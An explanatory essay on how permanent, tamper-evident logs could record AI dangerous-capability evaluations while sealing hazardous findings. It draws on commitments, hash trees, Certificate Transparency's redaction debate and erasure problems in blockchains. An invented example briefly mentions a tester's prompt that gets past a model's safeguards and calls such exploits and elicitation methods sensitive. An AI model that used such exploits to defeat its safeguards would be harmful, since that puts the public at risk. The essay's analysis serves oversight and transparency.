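# Permanent Public Records of AI Evaluations and the Withholding of Hazardous Findings

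## What a permanent evaluation record is for, and why some findings are withheld

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside firms run their own. The results influence whether developers release a model and with what safeguards. Several leading companies publish the results in "model reports" and use them to support important claims about risk, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. But many of those reports leave out how the testers worked, what the model produced and how the results led to the final judgement.

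A model report is usually a file on the developer's own website. The developer chooses which tests to include and can replace the file at any time. An append-only log would take away that freedom, because people can add entries to it but nobody can remove or alter one without detection. However, an evaluation can produce findings that would help a criminal, and it can also be wrong. In either case, somebody may have a good reason to want findings left out of the public record or changed.

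### What an evaluation produces, and which parts could do harm

An evaluation record preserves the model version, tasks, transcripts, scores and conclusions from a test. In an invented example, a developer tests a new model in March on 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The testers use a version without safety training, connect it to search tools and spend two weeks looking for the instructions that produce the best answers. They run the full set of questions five times, and the best run scores 71. A panel of virologists then reads the transcripts to decide whether the model needs extra safeguards before release, and concludes that it does. During the testing, one tester also finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards the developer had planned.

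Biological test questions become hazardous when published with their correct answers, because a troubleshooting question with its solution is laboratory advice. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of March 2025, members of this industry body give their preliminary view that developers should publish one sample question, with details such as the name of the virus removed. Transcripts carry more risk, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that detailed ones might reveal information about particular pathogens, weak points in the safeguards, or the scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.

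The two weeks of prompting, which researchers call elicitation, also produced something useful to an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on testing for dangerous capabilities is in everyone's interest, but that methods for drawing more of them out of a system could be sensitive to share. Experts disagree about which work is too sensitive. Many of those the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods made public, but too few for the Forum to recommend it. There is less dispute about the prompt that defeats the safeguards, which is a working exploit. The Forum would share it only with those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency, until the flaw is fixed or a set period, perhaps twelve months, has passed.

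The headline finding, "71, yes", is usually safe to publish. But the Forum acknowledges that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive if it confirms a specific new biological threat, and that naming the model may be unwise if the model is easy to exploit.

Evaluators can make their findings safer to publish by testing harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "benign proxy tasks", such as making a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria, which researchers use partly because studying real weapons work, or publishing the study, could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Proxy results are weaker evidence, however, because someone still has to argue from the harmless task to the harmful one. Developers also sort tests by sensitivity. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*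 (2026), Meta divided its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private ones on workflows that lead directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

### Information hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A false result can also do a lot of damage, but publishing the correct result remedies it, and there is no similar remedy once accurate instructions for causing harm have been published.

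Bostrom distinguished several ways information can lead to harm, and three of them fit the invented evaluation closely. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a genetic sequence or the model's answer to question 38. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a general approach can be enough to guide a capable person, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard comes from pointing at facts that may already be in the open literature. Someone who wants to do damage must search through many possible methods, and a report that this model is unusually good at one of them shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. An entry titled "withheld: enhancement of virus X" could therefore draw an adversary's attention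 to that work.

His catalogue is deliberately broad. It includes the risks that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property and that embarrassing facts cause distress or damage a reputation. By that definition, a company that hides a bad score is managing an information hazard. A narrower definition, in which a hazard is a danger to third parties, is more useful for evaluation records. Commercial secrecy and embarrassment are then separate motives, which concern the developer's own interests. In the invented case, the transcript in which the model rescues a failed virus culture is a hazard. The code that connects the model to its search tools is mostly a trade secret. If the developer had told investors in January that the model knew little biology, the score of 71 would be an embarrassment.

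In practice, the motives for withholding information are mixed. The Frontier Model Forum would keep training data private because of misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards, and Charnock and colleagues treat both leaks of intellectual property and leaks of dangerous detail as security problems. Someone reading a redacted paragraph cannot tell which motive led to the redaction. Bostrom takes the hazards seriously, but he also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders argue for secrecy.

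Some of the experts behind the Forum's brief want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may publish little beyond an overall risk level. This is sensible for limiting hazard, but it leaves the public least able to check the alarming results, which are the ones a developer has most reason to be embarrassed about.

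### Three abuses and three needs

A permanent record can expose selective reporting. Suppose the five runs in the same invented evaluation scored 48, 52, 55, 63 and 71, and the developer publishes only the 52. The report is selective even if every word of it is true. Charnock and colleagues mention both this cherry-picking of runs and a subtler version, in which a developer reports only results with the safeguards switched on. An append-only log helps if the testers must enter each run before they know its score, because readers can then see five entries and one published result, and ask about the other four.

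Suppose the developer released the model on 1 April, ran the tests in May and dated the report 20 March, so that the safety work seems to have come first. A log makes such backdating hard by fixing the order of entries. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for keeping evidence of what AI agents did, traces the method to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta. They linked records in a chain, each carrying a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of what came before, so that nobody can insert an earlier record without changing all the later ones. NovaFabric adds a timestamp from a trusted outside service. The chain and the timestamp don't prove when the testers did their work, but they do prove that the report existed by a certain date, which is enough to expose the false date in this case.

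The remaining abuse is silently revising a published report. In September, the developer changes the 71 on its website to a 61 and the panel's "yes" to a "no". Someone who first reads the report in October has no reason to suspect that another version existed. If the log holds a hash of the March report, the hash of the October file will not match it.

Permanence conflicts with the need to withhold hazardous findings. The developer has to withhold the transcript about the virus culture, and publishing it in a log that stores full text would expose it for ever. People also do not always recognise a hazard at once. If a virologist spots the dangerous passage a year after publication, nobody can remove it from an append-only log.

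Correction is a milder problem. In May the testers find four mistakes in the answer key, and the best score should have been 67. They can add an entry with the new figure and the reason for it, leaving the old figure visible beside it. Retraction goes further. In June the testers discover that all 100 questions were in the model's training data, so the score measured memory and supports no conclusion about skill. They can leave the entry in place and add a withdrawal notice, which publicly marks it as no longer valid. With either remedy, people will go on quoting the 71 from the original entry, perhaps without having seen the notice. But a record arguably ought to show both the error and its correction. Withholding is different in kind, because once people have read a published recipe, no later entry can undo that.

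### Permanent need not mean public

A permanent evaluation record can realistically be "tamper-evident", meaning that any change to it is detectable. People who argue about such records often use the stronger term "immutable", meaning that nobody can change them at all, but hardly any digital record meets that standard because whoever controls the disk can wipe it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach aimed only at detection because they considered it impractical to stop an untrustworthy operator from destroying or altering records in its own custody. In their design, the operator publishes a signed fingerprint of the whole log after each new entry, and auditors demand proof that each fingerprint is consistent with the earlier ones. Hash trees make this check efficient even for very long logs.

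The log needs auditors because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines it. An operator could also show one history to a regulator and another to the press unless the two compare fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that at least one auditor cannot be corrupted. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents, similarly warns that a log an organisation runs for itself may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation. It proposes placing the hashes somewhere outside the organisation's control.

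An entry can also be permanent without being public. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The attacker can't read entries made before the break-in, or change or destroy them without detection. A record can therefore be both secret and tamper-evident, while a model report on a company's website is public and easy to alter. Much of the apparent conflict between permanent records and dangerous findings comes from treating permanence and public access as the same property. The hypothetical developer needs a transcript that can't be altered unnoticed after March and that most people never see. The standard tool for meeting both needs is a cryptographic commitment.

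### Hashes, salts and commitments

A modern hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to the file. Cryptographers also want the function to be collision-free. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* defines this as making it computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output.

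Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares a commitment to a locked, opaque box. The sender puts a message inside and hands over the box, and sends the key later. Two properties make this useful. The commitment is hiding if the recipient learns nothing about the message before the box opens, and binding if the sender cannot open it to reveal any message other than the original. With a hash function H, the box is a single line:

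c = H(salt || report)

The salt is a string of random bits, and the two bars mean that the developer joins the salt and the report end to end before hashing them. The developer publishes c in March and keeps the salt and the report private. Later it may release both to the public or give them to one regulator under a confidentiality agreement. In either case, whoever receives them can recompute the hash and compare it with the same c.

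Without the salt, an outsider could recover a short message by hashing every possible input, with no need to reverse the hash function. Suppose the developer seals only the panel's yes or no and the score out of 100, without a salt. There are two possible verdicts and 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so there are only 202 possible messages. An outsider hashes "no, 0", then "no, 1", and so on up to "yes, 100", compares each result with the published c, and finds that "yes, 71" matches. A laptop does this in far less than a second. Uncertainty about the exact wording helps very little, since a thousand possible phrasings would raise the count to just 202,000. Spain's data protection authority has made the same point about telephone numbers. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing*, the chance of identifying a hashed message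 rises with what an outsider knows about it, for example that it is a Spanish number from a certain operator.

With a secret salt of 128 random bits, the outsider has to guess the salt as well as the message, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible salts. Rotem shows that an attacker who makes q guesses finds the right salt with a probability of at most q/(2^128 − q). For a trillion guesses a second over a thousand years, that limit is about one in 10^16. Binding depends on the length of the hash. With the same number of guesses, an attacker would have a probability below one in 10^32 of finding two reports with the same 256-bit hash. Both figures assume that H is a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is, though Rotem notes that nobody has yet broken a natural scheme with a security proof of this type.

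The salt must stay secret until the opening, because anyone who has it again needs only 202 guesses. It must have a fixed length, or the developer could later claim that the first characters of the report were the end of the salt. Someone must also keep it safe, because without it nobody can check the report against c.

A commitment in an append-only log has to stay hidden from future attackers as well as present ones, because nobody can take it down when better attacks arrive. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, point out that binding typically has to withstand only the computing power a cheat has now, whereas hiding has to withstand whatever an attacker may acquire far into the future. Quantum computers could in principle cut the search for a 128-bit salt to something like 2^64 steps,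 so for a secret meant to last decades, a 256-bit salt is a worthwhile precaution that adds only sixteen bytes.

None of this guarantees that the report is true. The developer could have invented the transcripts, tested a weaker model than the one it released, or told the panel what to conclude, and c would still verify. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can always insert garbage into a log. Other tools address parts of this gap. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a statement about hidden data is true, and special hardware can attest to which program ran.

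A commitment also doesn't show that the sealed report is the only one. The developer could seal "no, 52" and "yes, 71" on the same day and open whichever suits it in the autumn. If both commitments are in a public log under the developer's name, outsiders can at least ask about the unopened one. But if a run was never logged, they can find it only with an independent count of the runs, either from an evaluator who was present or from records of the computing time the tests used.

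## Certificate Transparency: a public log and the rejected proposal to redact it

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs that record web certificates. A certificate is a small signed file that browsers use to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files, and each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. The first logs opened in 2013, and the system has since recorded billions of entries, so it is good evidence of how a permanent public record works at scale. It also led to a long argument over whether such a record could omit information that companies wanted to keep private.

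Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can sign a certificate for any site, so an intruder needs to break into only one of them. In July 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered every Google address. They used it to intercept Gmail traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not disclose it. Google learned of the false certificate only at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

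Google had no public list where it could have found the certificate earlier. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described how to build one. Before issuing a certificate, the authority signs a preliminary version, the precertificate, and sends it to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, and the browser checks them whenever someone visits the site. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks the required timestamps.

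A forger who wants a certificate to work in Chrome has to leave a public record of it in the logs. The site's owner, or a monitoring service the owner hires, can find that record by searching for the site's name. Logging does not prevent forgery, and how well it protects a site depends on how well the owner or the service searches the logs.

### A hash tree with four entries

The log's operator is a company, and it could be dishonest or hacked. A hash tree lets outsiders check the operator's work without downloading the whole log. Take a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair of pairs:

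a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

p = H(a || b), q = H(c || d)

root = H(p || q)

The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The root is only 32 bytes long, but it fixes all four certificates and their order, because changing one letter in B would change b, then p, then the root. (The actual standard puts one marker byte in front of a certificate and a different one in front of a pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.)

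Suppose a browser has certificate C and the signed root, and needs to check whether C is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, d and p. The browser hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log. The browser can check this without receiving A, B or D.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. A proof for n entries needs about log2(n) hashes, which is 2 for four entries, 10 for a thousand and 30 for a billion. Thirty hashes take up 960 bytes. According to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), one log run by the certificate authority DigiCert held 1.25 billion entries, for which a proof needs at most 31 hashes.

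An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the operator has removed or altered other entries since yesterday. An auditor can check that with a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree is the older one with entries added at the end. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log held only A, B and C. That root was H(p || c), because C had no entry to pair with. The log now has four entries and the root H(p || q). The operator sends p, c and d. The auditor computes H(p || c) and compares it with the saved root, then computes q from c and d and compares H(p || q) with the new root. Both checks use the same p. If the operator had replaced B in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different p, and no set of three hashes would pass both checks unless the operator could find two inputs with the same hash. Consistency proofs also grow with log2(n), so an auditor can follow a log of a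 billion entries by saving one root and checking about a kilobyte at each visit.

### Split views and witnesses

The proofs do not stop a log operator from showing different histories to different people. The operator can keep one tree with the forged Google certificate for the victims in Iran, and another without it for Google. Each tree is append-only and all its proofs are valid, so Google and the victims won't notice the difference unless they compare root hashes.

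Blagov and Helm (2020) call this a "partitioning attack". One countermeasure is gossip, in which browsers and monitors share the roots they have seen. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, worked on a gossip protocol, but not many people had read the draft, according to the minutes of one of its meetings (IETF, 2017).

Independent witnesses are a simpler solution. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old one and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers accept only roots with enough witness signatures. Suppose a log has five witnesses and a root needs four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Witnesses handle only hashes,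 so they could check a log of sealed evaluation reports without access to the reports.

Chrome's certificate policy does not require witness signatures. It has a rule about two log operators, so an attacker has to corrupt both, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says that Google tests whether logs are "append-only and consistent from every point of view". This is a reasonable defence in practice, but Google does much of the checking that a set of witnesses would share.

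### The dispute over host names

A log that shows every certificate also shows the names of a company's machines. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) gives the example of payments.example.com, a name from which an attacker can infer what the server does. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) found that the logs make it easier to discover domains and services previously unknown to outsiders. Roberts and Levin, in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, point out that administrators may put revealing details in a certificate without realising that the logs will make them permanently public.

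Entrust, a certificate authority, favoured redaction, which would hide the private part of a domain name so that the log showed only `?.example.com`. According to the IETF's *State of Redaction*, drafts of a new version of the standard had included some form of redaction since April 2014. The matter became urgent in 2016 because Google had told Symantec, then a leading authority, to log every certificate it issued from 1 June. Google required this because Symantec had improperly issued a series of certificates. Some of Symantec's customers had been opting out of logging.

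Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, opened the debate on Chrome's behalf. He ruled out unlimited redaction because a monitor can learn nothing from an entry such as `*.?.com`. He was willing to discuss a narrower rule, under which an authority could log `?.secret.example.com` but not `?.example.com`. The latter might stand for a test server or for www.example.com, the company's main site, and different teams often run the two. A monitor for the main site would have to raise an alarm at every such entry.

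Symantec wanted the shorter form. Its managers replied that most customers who kept certificates out of the logs used names like secret.example.com, and that the narrower rule would force them to rename their internal networks. Michael Klieman of Symantec also argued that redaction affected only the organisation that redacted its own information. Sleevi disagreed. He said that someone who bought example.com from a previous owner and found several entries for `?.example.com` in the logs could not tell whether a stranger still held a working certificate for the main site. Researchers who scan the logs and warn owners about odd certificates would also lose their evidence. His more basic objection was that the certificate authority would do the redacting rather than the domain's owner, and the logs existed because authorities had failed to represent owners' wishes.

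Peter Bowen, one of redaction's serious defenders, argued that nobody should have to expose more of a network than they otherwise would "just because they want security". He noted that the internet's naming system already had safeguards to stop outsiders from listing all the names under a domain, and warned that companies might leave internal services unencrypted to keep their names private. This is a strong point, since a transparency rule that drives people away from encryption makes them less safe.

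Several participants proposed compromises. Andrew Ayer suggested that redaction should require the domain owner's permission, given in a public record attached to the domain. Sleevi liked this because it would stop an authority from redacting by default, but outsiders could not check months later what the record had said on the day the certificate was issued. Adam Langley, one of the original designers, considered encrypting the hidden part with a key belonging to the domain's owner and logging the encrypted text, so that only the owner could read it. He saw that owners would lose their keys and that the buyer of a domain would not have the old one. Proving that the encrypted text contained the right name would also require a zero-knowledge proof, which he doubted certificate authorities could manage.

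### Why hashing the names did not settle it

The IETF drafts used hashes to hide parts of names. *Certificate Transparency* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017) replaces each hidden part with a question mark and a hash computed from that part and an identifier for the certificate's key. Because the identifier is in the log entry, anyone can hash likely names until one matches. Manger had raised this problem with an earlier draft, noting that if a company used eight-digit customer numbers as names, an attacker would need only 100 million hashes, which takes seconds.

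A secret salt would stop the guessing, and Manger proposed one that would appear in the final certificate but not in the log. But the owner of example.com also relies on guessing, because it can hash the name of each of its machines to find out which one an entry refers to. With a secret salt, the owner would need the final certificate to do this, and if the certificate is forged, the forger has it. The draft left the choice open. It also acknowledged that anyone who comes across a full certificate can submit it to a log, which makes the redaction futile. Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, summed up the state of the successive designs as "CAs and Browsers both unhappy."

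By then, Sleevi (2016) had announced in *Name Redaction*, on 24 May, that Chrome would not recognise redacted entries unless somebody addressed the concerns raised in the discussion, though he said this was not an outright rejection of the idea. If a certificate authority put redacted entries in logs that Chrome trusted, those entries would count as commitments to issue invalid certificates.

Symantec put its redacted entries in a separate log, Deneb, which was not on Chrome's list, so a timestamp from Deneb did not help make a certificate acceptable in Chrome. On 3 June, however, Ayer pointed to a redacted Symantec entry in two logs that Chrome did trust. Symantec said that it had submitted such entries only to Deneb and could not control what others did with them. Anyone can copy an entry from one public log to another, because the authority's signature is valid in both. Sleevi replied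 that he had hoped Symantec would make the signature on each redacted entry invalid before logging it, so that no other log would accept the entry. He added that signing the entries with separate keys would also have worked.

The redaction draft expired in July 2017. That November, *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (Hall, 2017) announced an attempt by Entrust, Comodo, Secom and other certificate authorities to revive it. They proposed that a domain owner who found a suspicious redacted entry could ask the authority for details, and that the authority would decide whether to disclose them if the certificate's holder objected. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of both sides, explains that letting the holder veto disclosure would also let an attacker veto it. Without a veto, anyone who can pass as the domain's owner, or who buys the domain later, could uncover names the holder wanted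 to hide. The IETF never adopted a redaction standard.

Companies have other ways to keep names private. They can buy a wildcard certificate for `*.example.com`, which covers every machine one level below the domain. The log entry doesn't show where the company uses the certificate, but it does show the certificate's full scope, so an owner who did not order it knows at once that the main site is at risk. The drawback, as Hall points out, is that companies tend to copy one key onto hundreds of servers. Companies can also run a private certificate authority that only their own computers trust, or switch off the logging requirement in browsers they manage. Both options are awkward when contractors bring their own laptops.

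Until recently, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate if the customer accepted that Chrome would reject it. From 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert (2026), which bought Symantec's certificate business in 2017, therefore ended its customers' right to opt out of logging, effective 1 June, and tells customers who want to keep names private to use private certificates.

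### What an evaluation log could afford to hide

The redaction proposals would have left most of each log entry in place, and according to Mozilla's summary, monitors could still have detected nearly all the technical violations they detect now. But companies wanted to hide the name, which an owner needed to recognise a forgery. Without it, the log would still have produced valid proofs, but it would no longer have served the purpose for which Google's engineers built it.

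Whether redaction would do the same damage to an evaluation record depends on which abuse the log is meant to expose. If a developer reports only one of five runs, readers can detect this by counting the log's entries, even if every transcript is sealed. But checking whether a panel of virologists judged the transcripts fairly requires someone to read them, so a public log that seals them is not enough, however many witnesses co-sign its root.

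Withheld material is easier to handle in an evaluation log than in a certificate log. Any domain owner in the world might need to see a hidden host name, and that name helps identify which team should look. A sealed transcript has only a few readers, known in advance, such as a regulator and an outside evaluator, so the developer can show it to them without publishing it. Sleevi's objection about who does the redacting is harder to answer. A developer that decides which parts of its own evaluation are too dangerous to publish is like a certificate authority that decides which names to hide from the people checking on it.

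### How logs discard old entries

Because certificates expire, logs can eventually discard them. Chrome's log policy requires operators to divide new logs into shards that each accept only certificates expiring within a certain period, such as the second half of 2026. Before this rule, logs kept growing. A participant in the 2019 discussion *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* cited one with 159 million certificates, 35% of them expired, and warned that such logs would become more expensive to run and less useful.

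Once a shard's period is over, no working certificate depends on it. The operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final signed root and later switches the shard off. On 1 March 2021, the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt froze its shards for 2019 and 2020. It scheduled their deletion for 1 April, while Google kept read-only copies of the main ones. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced a similar closure of old shards for 4 June 2026, and the next day Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain a public archive of closed logs, asked for the few shards it still lacked.

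None of this breaks the tamper evidence. The operator closes a whole shard openly, and the other shards have their own trees and roots. Anyone with a copy of the closed shard can recompute its final root and compare it with the one the operator signed. If even one certificate has been altered, the two won't match. But the entries can't be recovered from the root, and Certificate Transparency leaves their long-term preservation to whoever is willing to store them.

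*How to redact an entry* (2016), a message to the IETF's mailing list, suggested removing a single entry from a live log by replacing it with a marker that contains only its hash. The rest of the tree depends on the entry's hash, not its text, so the root and every other proof would stay valid. Anyone could see that something was missing and where.

Since April 2025 Chrome has accepted "static" logs, which publish their hash tree as ordinary files and add new entries within a minute. Let's Encrypt now runs only static logs. It closed its older ones under the plan in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). A 2026 IETF draft would build the hash tree into the certificates themselves, partly to save space, because each certificate now has to come with separate signatures from the logs.

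Evaluation records could use the same trees and proofs, but not the same deletion schedule. Hardly anyone needs a web certificate after it expires, but an evaluation may become more important with age, for instance if investigators want to know what a developer knew about a model three years before an accident. A log of evaluations would have to keep its old shards, and its founders would need to decide at the start who stores them and who pays.

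## Illegal content in the Bitcoin blockchain, and ledgers built to allow deletion

Operators of certificate logs can delete old entries because certificates expire. Entries in the blockchain, the ledger of the digital currency Bitcoin, have no expiry date. The blockchain has recorded every Bitcoin payment since the currency launched in 2009, and thousands of computers called nodes keep copies of it. Anyone who pays a fee can add to it, and no single operator can refuse or remove an entry. People have used it to store messages, wedding pictures and, in a few cases, material that is probably illegal to possess.

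### How a file gets into a ledger of payments

A Bitcoin transaction has one or more outputs, each of which assigns money to an address. A common type of address is a 20-byte hash of the recipient's public key. Nodes can't check whether anyone holds the matching private key until somebody tries to spend the money, so a user can put 20 bytes of a file where the address should be. Storing a 2,000-byte text this way takes 100 outputs. At August 2017 prices, it would have cost a little under $40, including about $2.60 in coins that nobody can spend.

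Bitcoin also has a field intended for data, called OP_RETURN, which for years held up to 80 bytes. Miners, who gather transactions into blocks, can add a short message to each block they create.

Each block contains a hash of the previous block, as in Haber and Stornetta's chain, and the root of a hash tree of its own transactions. Miners must also find a number that makes the block's hash unusually small. This search, known as proof of work, takes a great deal of computing. A forger who changed one byte of a transaction from 2013 would have to redo the proof of work for every block since. A new node normally downloads the whole history to check it. It can then discard old blocks to save space, but other nodes must keep them so that future nodes can download them.

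### The 2018 survey

Matzutt, Hiller and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Arbitrary Blockchain Content on Bitcoin*, searched the entire ledger as of 31 August 2017, about 251 million transactions. They wrote detectors for the known ways of inserting data, including services that split a file across many outputs and reassemble it later. Another detector looked for transactions with at least 50 unspent outputs, all of the same tiny amount. Unspent outputs are a useful clue because when an output holds part of a file in place of a real address, no one has the private key needed to spend it.

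About 1.4% of Bitcoin transactions carried non-financial data, mostly in OP_RETURN and the miners' messages. From the data stored elsewhere, the researchers extracted 1,616 readable files, of which 87% were text and 9% were images. The file count is a lower bound because it includes only files that ordinary software could open.

They then examined the files by hand and found that most were harmless. Seven published intellectual property or secret keys, and at least two exposed a person's private details, such as addresses, bank accounts and passwords. Eight had sexual content, which was mild in five of them. Two of the other three listed a total of 274 links to child sexual abuse material. The third was a picture of a young woman that people on an online forum claimed was such material, though the researchers could not verify this.

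Even a few files matter because possession alone can be a crime. The researchers counted 112 countries that had ratified a treaty protocol against child sexual abuse material, and argued that running a node could become illegal in all of them. They admitted that no court had ruled on this. German law requires knowing possession, but they thought wide media coverage might be enough to establish knowledge. The BBC and the Guardian were among the many outlets that then covered their survey. Their research group, COMSYS (2018), complained that most of the articles were sensational and focused on facts that had been public for five years.

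### The fight over data limits

Since 2023, a method called Ordinals has let users store whole images in the part of a transaction that holds signatures. In October 2025, the developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, raised its default limit on OP_RETURN from about 80 bytes to about 100,000. They argued that people were already getting round the old limit, often by storing data in fake addresses. This burdens nodes more than OP_RETURN does, because every node has to track the fake addresses as if someone might spend the money sent to them. Opponents expected more spam and illegal files, and many switched to Bitcoin Knots, a rival version with tighter limits.

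But neither program's limit controls what ends up in the ledger. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Core vs Alternative Implementations Explained* (2026) distinguishes relay policies, which each node uses to choose the pending transactions it passes on, from consensus rules, which determine whether a block is valid for everyone. If a miner puts a large file into a valid block, a node running Knots has to accept the file along with the rest of the block.

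The opponents therefore tried to change the consensus rules. According to Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, their proposal, BIP-110, would have temporarily limited non-financial data in transactions, and its supporters presented it as a way to reduce spam. The rules took effect on 8 August 2026 among the nodes that had adopted them. Luke Dashjr, who maintains Knots, writes in *Draft BIP* that nearly all miners deliberately produced blocks that broke the rules. He considers those blocks invalid, but even by his account the miners had the computing power. The minority's chain stalled, and its supporters later relaunched it with a different proof-of-work function. The proposal would have restricted only new data, so the files from the survey would have stayed in the blockchain.

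### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. But people whose passwords are in Bitcoin's ledger have no obvious organization to ask.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance in April 2025 and the final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. The final guidelines reject technical impossibility as an excuse. Under them, an organisation that did not plan for deletion when it designed its system may have to delete the whole blockchain.

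This provoked strong objections during the consultation. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani replied that the board had overlooked the technology's defining feature, and ADAN, a French industry association, called the right to erasure incompatible with it. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) answered that most critical comments were based on misunderstandings of the law or fell outside the board's remit. It did not accept that immutability overrides the GDPR. The legal logic is sound, since otherwise any company could escape a duty to delete data by choosing a database that can't delete it. But the board has no practical means of enforcing deletion against thousands of anonymous nodes around the world, and its advice will mostly affect organisations that have not yet built their systems.

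Those organisations are advised to keep personal data off the chain and to prefer a "permissioned" blockchain, in which a known authority or group decides who can take part, so that somebody is responsible for answering requests. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2025), has demonstrated erasure on a network based on Ethereum, another large blockchain. Its procedure includes finding the affected records and issuing a new version of the software, with agreed rules for handling the inconsistencies that deletion causes. A consortium could agree on such rules, but Bitcoin's users could not agree even on a limit for new data.

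The EDPB is less strict about simple errors. Like a withdrawal notice, a later transaction can sometimes cancel an earlier one while leaving it visible.

Erasure law covers only personal data. A virologist might use it to have her name removed from an evaluation record, but it gives nobody a right to have instructions for growing a virus removed.

### A hash with a secret key

Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017), in *Redactable Blockchain*, designed a ledger whose keepers can edit old blocks without breaking the chain. They replaced one of the hashes that link the blocks with a chameleon hash, an idea they credit to the cryptographers Krawczyk and Rabin. For most people it works like any other hash, but whoever knows a secret number can find a second input with the same output. The simplest version is:

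CH(m, r) = g^m h^r, with h = g^x

Here m is the content of the block, r is a random number stored beside it, and x is the secret. Because h = g^x, the hash equals g^(m + xr), so two blocks have the same hash whenever m + xr is the same for both. To replace m with a new message m', the holder of x computes:

r' = r + (m − m')/x

A small example uses g = 4 and keeps only remainders after division by 23. The powers of 4 then repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents can be reduced modulo 11. If x = 3, then h = 4^3 = 64, or 18 modulo 23. The original block has m = 5 and r = 7. Its exponent is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, or 4 modulo 11, so its hash is 4^4 = 256, or 3 modulo 23.

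The holder now wants the block to contain 8 instead of 5, so r' = 7 + (5 − 8)/3 = 6. The exponent is still 8 + 3 × 6 = 26, so the hash is still 3 and the next block needs no change. The proof of work also stays valid, because miners compute it from the output of the chameleon hash.

Anyone without x would have to work it out from g and h. That takes at most ten guesses in this example, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on ordinary computers in the very large groups that real systems use.

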